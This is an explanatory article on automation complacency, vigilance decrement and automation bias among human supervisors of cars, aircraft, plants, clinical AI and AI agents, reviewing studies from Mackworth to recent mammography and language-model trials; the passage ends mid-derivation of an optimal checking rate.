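# Automation complacency and failed handoffs between AI systems and human supervisors

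## The job of the human backup

Automation complacency is the tendency to check an automated system less than the situation requires, usually because the system has been reliable. A handoff is the transfer of control from a machine to the person supervising it, and complacency is one of the main reasons handoffs fail. Both problems matter because many safety arguments depend on that person. A driver sits at the wheel of a self-steering car in case it goes wrong. A doctor decides whether to heed a hospital computer's warning about a dangerous prescription. A user approves or stops the actions of an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks, as it edits files and runs commands.

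Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a primary means of reducing risk and calls for overseers who can spot anomalies, resist over-reliance and override the system. They object that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. A test car in Tempe, Arizona, had a safety driver on board when it struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

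### From operator to supervisor

When automation takes over the continuous part of a process that an operator controlled by hand, the operator is left with a different job, which engineers call supervisory control. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. It compares the supervisor to a manager who gives staff general instructions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summaries.

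One account divides the human supervisor's job into five functions: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring what it does, intervening when necessary, and learning from the experience. A later list from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society adds diagnosing the problem between monitoring and intervening. The addition is sensible because a person may know that something is wrong without knowing what it is.

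Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that reopens the doors. This case is easy because the problem is in plain view, one button fixes it, and pressing the button by mistake does no harm. In a power station or an aircraft, the supervisor sees the process only through the computer's displays and cannot follow every event at once. How closely the supervisor checks then depends on how trustworthy the system seems, which may differ from how trustworthy it is.

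Human supervision can be arranged in several ways, and each fails differently. Some machines, including many AI agents, wait for approval before each action. This removes the time pressure, but the requests accumulate, and Mitchell and colleagues describe an "approval fatigue" in which users stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Other machines act continuously while a person watches and can interrupt. The person has to notice any problem without help, and the machine keeps acting in the meantime. In a third arrangement, the person stands by and may do something else until the machine alerts them. This seems the least demanding duty, but it gives no protection against silent failures, which the machine neither detects nor announces.

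### Five steps against the clock

A rescue has five steps. The supervisor must notice the problem or receive an alert, understand what is happening, decide what to do, act, and then stabilise the system, which means bringing it to a state where it no longer needs rescuing. The rescue succeeds only if

time available > time to notice + understand + decide + act + stabilise

People do not always take the steps in order. A driver may brake first and work out why afterwards. But time spent on one step usually leaves less for the others.

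Suppose a car is travelling at 70 mph (31.3 metres per second) towards a vehicle stopped in its lane, and the automation has not detected the vehicle and is not slowing down. If the driver can first see the stopped vehicle from 150 metres away, they have 4.8 seconds before the car reaches it at constant speed.

Stabilising here means braking to a halt. If the car can slow by 7 metres per second every second, a plausible figure for hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 70 metres to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration). At full speed the car would cover those 70 metres in 2.2 seconds, which leaves the driver 2.6 of the 4.8 seconds to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and move a foot to the pedal.

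An attentive driver can probably manage that, but one who spends the first two seconds looking at a phone has 0.6 seconds left for everything else. A driver who takes one second too long hits the stopped vehicle at about 47 mph.

Someone steering by hand would have the same 4.8 seconds, but automation can increase the time needed to respond, because a person who has not been driving may take longer over each step. Designers can shorten the steps, give earlier warning, or automate the urgent part entirely. Sheridan and Hennessy point to nuclear power stations, where electronics trigger the main emergency responses to extreme faults and the human supervisor takes the follow-up actions.

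### The driving levels

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that the engineering body SAE International first issued in 2014. It sorts driving features into six levels according to which tasks the driver and the system each perform.

| Level | What the system does while engaged | What the person must do |
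|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained; it may warn or brake in an emergency | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 (partial driving automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road at all times and correct the system |
| 3 (conditional driving automation) | Does all the driving under set conditions | Stay ready, and take over on request or after an evident failure |
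| 4 | Does all the driving under set conditions, and reaches a safe state unaided | Nothing |
| 5 | The same, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

For the human backup, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sums up Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor." The driver is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and perhaps hands off the wheel, and must catch whatever the system misses. A handout from the education campaign PAVE (2026) describes the Level 3 duty as "When the feature requests, you must drive."

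SAE International calls the Level 3 user's duty "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring. A person can hear a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. Similarly, a Level 3 user need not watch the road but must respond to a takeover request, the signal to resume control. The user must also respond to failures that anyone would feel, such as a burst tyre, even without a request. The user is not expected to notice a failure such as the glass falling out of a wing mirror.

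At Level 2 the driver has to notice the stopped vehicle, while at Level 3 the car has to detect it, or detect that it is reaching its own limits, and ask the driver to take over early enough to leave a workable time budget (the time between the request and the hazard or limit). SAE International specifies that a Level 3 system can keep driving for "at least several seconds" after a request, but gives no number. The arithmetic above shows how much the difference between three seconds and ten matters.

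If no one responds, some cars will stop in their lane. A Level 3 system may be able to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto an empty hard shoulder, but the definition of Level 3 does not guarantee this in every case. A Level 4 system must reach a safe stopped state by itself, so Level 4 is the first level at which the safety argument does not rely on a human backup.

These levels describe the role that the designer intends. SAE International states that a driver who neglects to watch the road still has the role of driver. Calling a feature "Level 2" therefore means that someone should be watching, but it isn't evidence that anyone is. The standard describes monitoring the user as a countermeasure to misuse, including over-reliance due to complacency, that is useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3.

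Carmakers are making the distinction between Level 2 and Level 3 harder for drivers to see. Huang (2026), in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model*, reports that they are concentrating on "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. SAE International does not define a Level 2+. Its levels are mutually exclusive, and a feature that needs constant supervision is Level 2, however well it drives. Drivers of these cars see fewer mistakes but have the same duty to catch them as drivers of other Level 2 cars.

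### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of why this job is hard is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on other people's studies and reported no new experiment. The argument starts from the designer's attitude. A designer who thinks people are unreliable tries to remove the operator, but some tasks resist automation. The operator keeps those tasks, often with little thought from the designer about whether they make a job that anyone can do.

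One task left to the human is watching for failures. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm could signal failures, but someone would still have to notice when the alarm was broken. Making operators write down readings does not help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

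Even an attentive supervisor cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when the computer was installed because it makes those decisions faster than a person, using more information. The supervisor can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the computer was brought in because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear how far the supervisor's judgement can be trusted. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". The problem has become more pressing with AI agents, which can produce plans and actions faster than their users can meaningfully review them.

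The operator's other remaining task is to take over when something goes wrong. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be a beginner. Beginners tend to overcorrect, which makes the process swing around its target, and they then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy control. Because something is already wrong when they take over, they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also worried that early automated plants relied on the experience of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. How much skill people actually lose is a separate empirical question.

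Knowledge of the current situation also goes out of date. Bainbridge observed that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once, such as a driver with only seconds to respond to a takeover request, acts on minimal information.

Bainbridge's advice depended on how much time there was to respond to a failure. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response must be automatic. If no reliable automatic response to such a failure exists and its consequences would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. For somewhat slower failures, operators can "buy time" with drilled responses if they practise often on a realistic simulator. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most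 successful automation, which rarely needs help, may therefore need the greatest investment in training people.

Automation can still be beneficial overall. Bainbridge cited a cockpit simulator study in which control was better with an autopilot, although manual control had been better on a simpler task. In another study she cited, pilots said they planned further ahead in aircraft emergencies because the autopilot freed them to think. The argument also depends on failures being rare. Where alarms are frequent, operators get plenty of practice, so a mediocre system may keep its supervisors better prepared than an excellent one.

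### Complacency and its neighbours

Four terms for what goes wrong with supervisors overlap in ordinary speech, and the car approaching the stopped vehicle helps to separate them.

Vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one watches for them. For example, a driver who has been watching the road attentively for an hour may miss a stopped vehicle. This can happen without misplaced trust, and it can affect a lookout on a ship with no automation.

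Automation complacency occurs when a person checks an automated system less because it has worked well. For example, a driver might look at a phone because the car has handled the same road every day for months.

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to act without one despite evidence that action is needed. For example, a driver sees a stopped vehicle ahead but waits because the dashboard shows a clear lane and no warning has sounded. The driver has noticed the evidence but gives more weight to the machine's output.

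A supervisor is out of the loop when they have lost situation awareness because the machine has been doing the work. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) uses human-factors researcher Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a driver may look up as soon as an alarm sounds but still need several seconds to understand the scene. Complacency often leads to this state, but a driver who is allowed to look away can be out of the loop without having been complacent.

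Authors do not keep to these boundaries. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which Gawron quotes, defines complacency as a state of mind, a "self-satisfaction" that may result in a lack of vigilance. In a 1997 paper that Gawron also reviews, David Kaber and Endsley listed vigilance decrement, complacency, loss of situation awareness and decay of manual skill as consequences of being out of the loop, and described complacency as over-trust in computers. Mitchell and colleagues classify complacency as a cognitive bias.

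Other researchers have treated complacency as a personality trait and measured it with a 20-item questionnaire, with items such as whether cash machines save time compared with bank tellers. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment in which 40 undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while doing two other tasks by hand. High scorers on the questionnaire did worse at the monitoring, but also at a tracking task that involved no automation. Complacency scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores on a questionnaire about everyday lapses such as missing road signs. The complacency scale may therefore measure general absent-mindedness as much as anything to do with machines. A study that reports "complacency" may have measured an attitude, a temperament or how often someone looked at a gauge, and only the last directly shows how much checking took place.

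## Why attention lapses when failures are rare

A well-trained, motivated supervisor who is wary of the machine can still miss a critical event. One reason is the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection as a watch goes on. Another is that people miss a larger share of events when those events are rare, even at the start of a watch. Most real monitoring jobs combine long watches with rare events, so the two effects are easy to confuse.

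### The clock test

During the Second World War, British radar operators on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips that revealed German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the US National Academies Press, reports that they missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were extensively trained and obviously motivated. The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, the psychologist whose work Bainbridge later cited, to investigate.

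Mackworth replaced the radar with a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step every second. It jumped two steps about once every two minutes on average, and observers had to report each jump. As Shalev explains in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, some observers watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour of the two-hour watch, then declined more slowly over the remaining 90 minutes. Other laboratories found larger losses. In two later experiments with about 30 signals an hour, observers detected roughly 70% of the signals at first and just over 50% by the end. Later research also found that the drop came earlier, with at least half of the loss in the first 15 minutes.

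The half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call halfway through a two-hour watch, urging the observer to try harder, did the same for a time. Mackworth told some observers that an aircraft would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals, but this warning made no difference.

### Failing to see and declining to report

An observer may detect fewer signals because they have become worse at telling signals from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by counting false alarms (reports of signals that were not there) as well as hits (reports of real ones).

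The theory assumes that every event gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies randomly. Signals give more evidence on average than non-signals, but the two ranges overlap. The observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold, called the response criterion. Two numbers describe performance:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

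Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.3%) is about −2. A higher d′ means signals stand out more clearly from noise, and a higher c means the observer is more reluctant to report a signal.

Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 84% to 69% during a watch. Either of these changes could produce the fall:

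| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2.3% | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Later, with a stricter criterion | 69% | 0.6% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Later, with lost sensitivity | 69% | 6.7% | 2.0 | 0.5 |

An observer who has adopted a stricter criterion can still distinguish signals from noise as well as before, and could catch the missed signals by reporting more readily. An observer who has lost sensitivity could catch them only by raising even more false alarms.

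In 1963, one team found that observers adopted a stricter criterion and another found that they lost sensitivity, and researchers have disagreed since then about which change occurs. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, traces the dispute. By 1977, the prevailing view was that a stricter criterion usually explained most or all of the decline. A meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, with an average effect size of 0.73. The loss depended heavily on the task. When observers had to compare each sight or sound with a remembered standard, the predicted effect size rose from almost nothing at the slowest pace of events to about 1.0 at the fastest.

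In 2016 Thomson, Besner and Smilek argued that much of this loss might be an artefact. Observers in many vigilance tasks make almost no false alarms. If the false alarm rate starts at zero, it cannot fall when the criterion becomes stricter, so the formula counts the whole drop in hits as lost sensitivity. To test this, they had people look for names of four-legged animals in a stream of words that also included names of other animals as tempting wrong answers. When the analysis was limited to the targets and these tempting words, the criterion became stricter over time and sensitivity did not fall. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the earlier literature.

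A third possibility is that the observer sometimes stops attending altogether. Such lapses reduce hits and false alarms together, so they can resemble a stricter criterion. McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the two by using signals of different strengths, since someone who is not attending will miss even an obvious one. They found lapses, a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies using the same method confirmed only the lapses and the stricter criterion. A conference poster by Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also favours a criterion shift over lost sensitivity.

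The newer evidence suggests that the 1995 analysis overstated how often sensitivity falls. Sensitivity probably does fall in some fast, demanding tasks, but more often, people who watch for a long time become reluctant to report what they see or briefly stop looking.

### Competing explanations

People rate vigilance tasks as hard work on NASA's standard workload questionnaire, as Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) point out. This is evidence against the traditional explanation, underload, which holds that a monotonous task lowers arousal, because such a task should feel undemanding. Arousal still seems to play some part, because caffeine and the stimulant modafinil reduce but do not eliminate the vigilance decrement.

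A related idea is that routine makes people mindless, so their thoughts wander. Grier and colleagues compared an ordinary vigilance task with one designed to encourage mindlessness, in which people pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back for the rare signal. Performance declined in both tasks, and workload and stress were equally high. They concluded that vigilance involves effort rather than mindlessness. The result counts against the view that people drift off because the task takes no effort. It does not rule out mind-wandering, since keeping their minds on something dull may be what tires people.

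Resource theory holds that each judgement draws on a limited mental supply, which continuous watching uses up faster than it recovers. It predicts that performance will decline more steeply when events come faster or put more load on memory, and that it will recover after rest. The effects of pace support the theory, as does the recovery of Mackworth's observers after rest. But the theory does not readily explain why a phone call would restore performance, and some complex tasks produce less decline than it would suggest. In experiments from the 1960s with between 6 and 36 places where a signal could appear, observers showed little or no decline over several hours, although they missed signals throughout.

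Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015) proposed a resource-control account, in which the supply of attention stays constant but people gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task, and more of it goes to mind-wandering. Motivation, variety and better strategies should therefore help. The telephone call fits this account, as does a finding that more varied scenery reduced the decline in monotonous simulated driving. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, object that if better strategies reliably worked, decades of workplace evidence would look different. They note that even experienced meditators eventually decline on objective measures. This is a good reason not to rely on willpower, but it does not show which mechanism causes the decline.

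Learning may also explain part of the decline. Observers may begin by expecting more signals than they get, and report fewer as they discover the true rate. In 1978, Craig analyzed 30 published studies and found strong support for this. Learning explains the stricter criterion well, but not why people lapse or why a rest helps. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no one explanation will cover everything, which seems right because each accounts for results that another cannot.

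### The effect of rarity

If people adjust to how often signals occur, rarity should affect detection separately from time spent watching. Baddeley and Colquhoun tested this in 1969 by varying the proportion of events that were signals from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms tended to decline as the session went on, and both were lower when signals were rarer. A break can reverse the effect of time, but it doesn't make signals more common.

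In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the same problem in visual search. In these experiments, people examine still images, usually for as long as they like, and decide whether a target is present. They miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which is called the low-prevalence effect. Later studies found this effect in searches for weapons in luggage and abnormalities in medical images, including among newly trained airport screeners and medical experts.

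In *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) looked for the effect in driving scenes. They showed licensed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. The clips ended just before the driver of the filming car reacted, so viewers could not use that driver's braking or swerving as a clue. After each answer, viewers learned whether they were right.

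Viewers missed 18% of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 40% when only 4% did. Their false alarm rate fell from 8.6% to 1.4%. Their ability to distinguish hazards (d′) did not change significantly, but they became much less willing to report them (c rose from 0.24 to 0.99). The effect remained when viewers could correct accidental responses.

In a further experiment with lower rates, viewers missed 37% of hazards when 10% of clips contained one and 57% when only 1% did. The 57% figure is imprecise because each of the 32 viewers saw just five hazards at the 1% rate. Half of the viewers had read a warning to look carefully for rare events because people often miss them, but it had no detectable effect.

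On these figures, making hazards rarer reduces the total number missed, even though each one is more likely to go unnoticed. Among 1,000 clips, viewers would miss about 37 of 100 hazards at the 10% rate and about 6 of 10 at the 1% rate. Testing supervisors on frequent failures can therefore overstate the proportion of rare ones they will catch. On this study's figures, a person who catches 82% of hazards in such a test might catch 43% on the job. Rarity would lower the detection rate even if the supervisor checked a reliable machine as carefully as an unreliable one.

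People can miss even very dangerous hazards more often when those hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the same data using danger ratings from 48 other drivers. Viewers missed fewer of the most dangerous hazards overall, but when they received full feedback, they still missed these hazards at least twice as often at the 4% rate as at the 50% rate. The effect of rarity on these hazards was less clear when viewers could correct their answers, which suggests that some of the misses were slips of the finger.

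Feedback also contributes to the difference in misses, which almost disappeared (27% against 24%) when Kosovicheva and colleagues stopped telling viewers whether they were right. Song and Wolfe still found a small effect with a more sensitive analysis. Real drivers rarely hear that they have missed something, but they often notice that they did not need to brake. Kosovicheva and colleagues suggest that this could make drivers less ready to respond to real hazards. Inserting test failures might counteract this by making failures more common.

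Judging a brief clip is still very different from supervising a car, because viewers had no control over the vehicle, nothing at stake and little time to see a situation develop. A driving simulator removes some of these differences. The Association for Psychological Science's *Would Motorcyclists Be Safer If There Were More of Them?* describes an experiment in which drivers looked for motorcycles and buses. When motorcycles were common, drivers spotted them from 51 metres farther away on average. At 60 km/h, that gives about three seconds of extra warning, more than the 2.6 seconds that the driver approaching a stopped vehicle had for everything before braking.

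### Evidence from real work

Critics have long objected that laboratory tasks are duller than real jobs. An experienced operator has other things to do, knows where trouble usually starts and can plan when to look. A 2000 study of nuclear power station operators found that they used such knowledge to monitor more effectively. The objection is also reasonable for driving. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the tasks in driving vigilance experiments and those that produced the classic decrement, so there is little basis for applying Mackworth's half-hour directly to driving.

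Research on attention lapses began with a failure at work, among radar operators whose lives could depend on what they saw. Performance also declines in simulations of real work. In the late 1970s the FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested 26 men and 26 women on a mock-up of a highly automated air traffic control display, with 10 signals in each half-hour. They took significantly longer to detect the signals as the two-hour session went on. Responding late is a smaller failure than missing a signal, but delay matters when a supervisor has only seconds to respond.

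Sharpe and colleagues draw on a review of research in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding settings. The review found that performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. Among lifeguards, the decline could begin after five minutes, and experience changed it but did not eliminate it. Effect sizes, measured as partial eta squared on a scale from 0 to 1, were often above 0.70. Sharpe and colleagues take this to mean that time on task explains most of the variation in performance, but that is too strong because the measure leaves out variation from other sources, such as lasting differences between people.

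Some of the other evidence is weaker. Radiologists become slower and less accurate after overnight shifts, and sailors who sleep badly have more lapses, but these findings may reflect lost sleep rather than long periods of watching. Accidents are reportedly twice as severe in jobs that demand high vigilance, but those jobs may be more dangerous anyway.

Sharpe and colleagues argue from this record that the problem remains unsolved and that attention may have a biological ceiling that training and motivation cannot raise much. They acknowledge that nobody has shown this ceiling exists, and that skilled operators can compensate in some settings. Whether or not it exists, they object that employers and regulators still assign people to watch for rare failures with no agreed standard, based on vigilance research, for how long one person should watch without a break.

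## How reliable automation lowers checking

Unlike Mackworth's observers, who only had to watch, most supervisors have other work, and they have a reason to turn to it when a machine seems to be working well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that people in this position miss failures they could have caught.

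### The 1993 experiment

Forty people took part across two experiments on a desktop flight simulator. In the main version, participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. A computer watched for system malfunctions and corrected them.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the same set-up with 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved off the center of its scale. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed it in four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key.

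Half the participants had automation of constant reliability, which caught 14 of every 16 malfunctions for some of them and 9 of 16 for the rest. The other half had variable automation, which switched between those two rates every ten minutes. On average, both halves therefore had the same number of failures to catch.

In the first ten minutes, people with constant automation and people with variable automation did not differ significantly in how many failures they caught. In every later block, the variable group caught significantly more. Their detection rate passed 80% after 40 minutes, while the constant group's rate stayed low.

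People whose automation always missed 7 malfunctions in 16 were no better at catching failures than people whose automation always missed 2. Since the level of reliability made no difference within this range, the rarity of failures cannot explain the effect of consistency. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that effect from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment": people form a view of a device when they first encounter it, and stop questioning that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

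The level of reliability may matter in other tasks. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* describes an experiment in which an aid became less accurate with no alert to users. People whose aid had started out 90% reliable reported a problem only after a larger decline than people whose aid had started out less reliable.

In the control condition of the 1993 study, monitoring was the only task. Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants in this condition detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The misses therefore seem to depend on having something else to attend to, since fatigue or boredom should have caused at least as many among people who only had gauges to watch.

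Parasuraman and colleagues found that people with constant automation did neither significantly better nor significantly worse at the joystick and pump tasks, which complicates this explanation. If people had moved their attention from the gauges to those tasks, they might have been expected to do better at them. Perhaps an occasional glance at a gauge takes too little attention to affect steering. But the researchers inferred where attention went from key presses and task scores, which cannot show where people were looking.

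### How checking declines

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, built a model of the process around attention. It can be set out as a sequence:

1. The automation performs well, and the supervisor comes to expect that it will go on doing so.
2. Other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention, and neglecting them has immediate consequences.
3. The supervisor samples the automated task less, either by looking less often or by taking in less with each look.
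4. Usually nothing goes wrong, which makes the reduced checking seem justified, so the supervisor checks still less.
5. When a silent failure comes, the supervisor is unlikely to be looking.

The fourth step is a feedback loop driven by biased information. A person who skips a check never learns about small failures that did no visible harm, so the machine's record looks better to them than it is.

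Similar feedback can occur without automation. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigations use the term, describes a near miss on a British railway in 2015. A track team had walked back from their work site while trains were still running. Nothing happened, so they assumed they could do it again after lunch.

Aviation incident reports support the part of the model about competing tasks. Gawron reviews an analysis of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, which found that situation awareness broke down mainly through failure to monitor. The most frequent reason for this failure was distraction by another task, which the analysts counted separately from over-reliance on automation. But pilots may find it easier to report a distraction than misplaced trust.

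Trust may not need to be a conscious attitude. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) simulates human performance with a connectionist model, in which simple linked units learn from experience. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the benefit of variable reliability and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator.

Telling people to be careful should have limited effect if their attention drifts because of what they experience. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also conclude that automation bias occurs in both individuals and teams, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

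Experiencing a failure partly restores checking. In the 1992 report, the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes and did not repair anything themselves. People who had worked with constant automation became better at catching malfunctions, but never as good as people used to variable automation. In experiments by Victor Riley that Gawron reviews, students were no less likely to use an automated aid after it had failed, and a third of pilots kept using one the whole time it was failing.

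### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, divides the effects of automation bias into two kinds of error. People make omission errors when an automated aid fails to flag a problem and they miss it too. They make commission errors when the aid gives a wrong instruction and they follow it, with or without checking.

Skitka gave 80 students a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported when they passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce 6 of 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another 6. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect but that their other instruments were always accurate.

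| Average result | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events, which shows that the events were easy to notice. Commission errors, in which students followed the aid's wrong instructions, were even more common. Only one student made none, and 23% followed all six wrong instructions.

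Students deferred to the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors.

If every event matters equally, the aid was still useful overall, because it led to about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about 6 fewer when it was silent or wrong. It would do more harm than good if the errors people make when it is silent or wrong are more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the errors it prevents. This is plausible wherever the machine fails mainly in unusual and dangerous situations.

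### Clinicians given wrong advice

Students have little at stake in a simulated flight, so professionals might do better. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested radiologists on breast X-rays. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists each rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

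| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study did not measure how the radiologists performed without AI, so these figures do not show how much harm the advice did. Some of the gap may come from correct suggestions raising their accuracy. The test was also artificial, because the AI was wrong in 30% of cases after a perfect start.

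Another mammography study recorded where readers looked. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. This direct evidence, which the 1993 experiment lacked, supports the claim that omission errors involve a loss of attention.

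Research has found similar errors with written advice from language models. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians diagnosed cases of blood disease before and after seeing a model's answer. When the answer was biased, their second diagnosis was often no better than the first, or worse. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help. They tended to rate the biased answers as neutral or poor, but, as with Skitka's students, their doubts did not prevent the errors. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with an odds ratio of 46 and a confidence interval from 6 to more than 5,800. An unchanged diagnosis may also mean only that the advice failed to help.

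*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI, a comparison missing from the study by Dratsch and colleagues. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as likely. This probably refers to the odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only from 10% or less. The review also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. Explanations of the AI's answer do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong one.

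Clinicians do not automatically follow a computer's advice, though. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025) describes an earlier trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model did not do significantly better, although the model alone did, so they must have passed over much of its correct advice. In a later trial on treatment decisions, the model's help improved physicians' performance, but not beyond what the model achieved alone.

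Most of these trials used written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested an AI that made suggestions by voice while physicians were still questioning the patient, and also found a sign of over-reliance. Across the trials, clinicians had difficulty telling good advice from bad. Better models will give bad advice less often, but if the attention model is right, clinicians will be less likely to catch it.

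### When checking less is sensible

In all these experiments, the researchers knew there was a failure to find. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not by itself show that someone was complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they object that the label blames the operator, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design". SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, explains the technical objection that showing complacency requires showing that the person checked the system less often than was optimal, and the optimal rate is very hard to define. Someone who checks at exactly the optimal rate will still miss failures that occur between checks.

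The basic rule for a single check is simple. It is worth making if

failure probability × cost of a miss × chance of catching it > cost of checking

Suppose a missed failure costs $10,000, a check catches 80% of failures in time, and checking takes $1 worth of attention from other work. A check prevents an expected loss of $8 if the chance of a failure is 1 in 1,000, but only 40 cents if the chance is 1 in 20,000. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance is above 1 in 8,000. On these assumptions, a supervisor who checks less as automation improves is behaving correctly.

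The same reasoning gives a normative sampling rate, meaning how often a person ought to look. Suppose that each check costs *k*, failures arrive at random at a rate of *λ* per hour, and an undetected failure does *c* worth of damage per hour until the next check reveals it. If the supervisor checks every *T* hours, the checks cost *k*/*T* per hour. A failure waits *T*/2 hours on average before discovery, so failures cost *λcT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when these two costs are equal:

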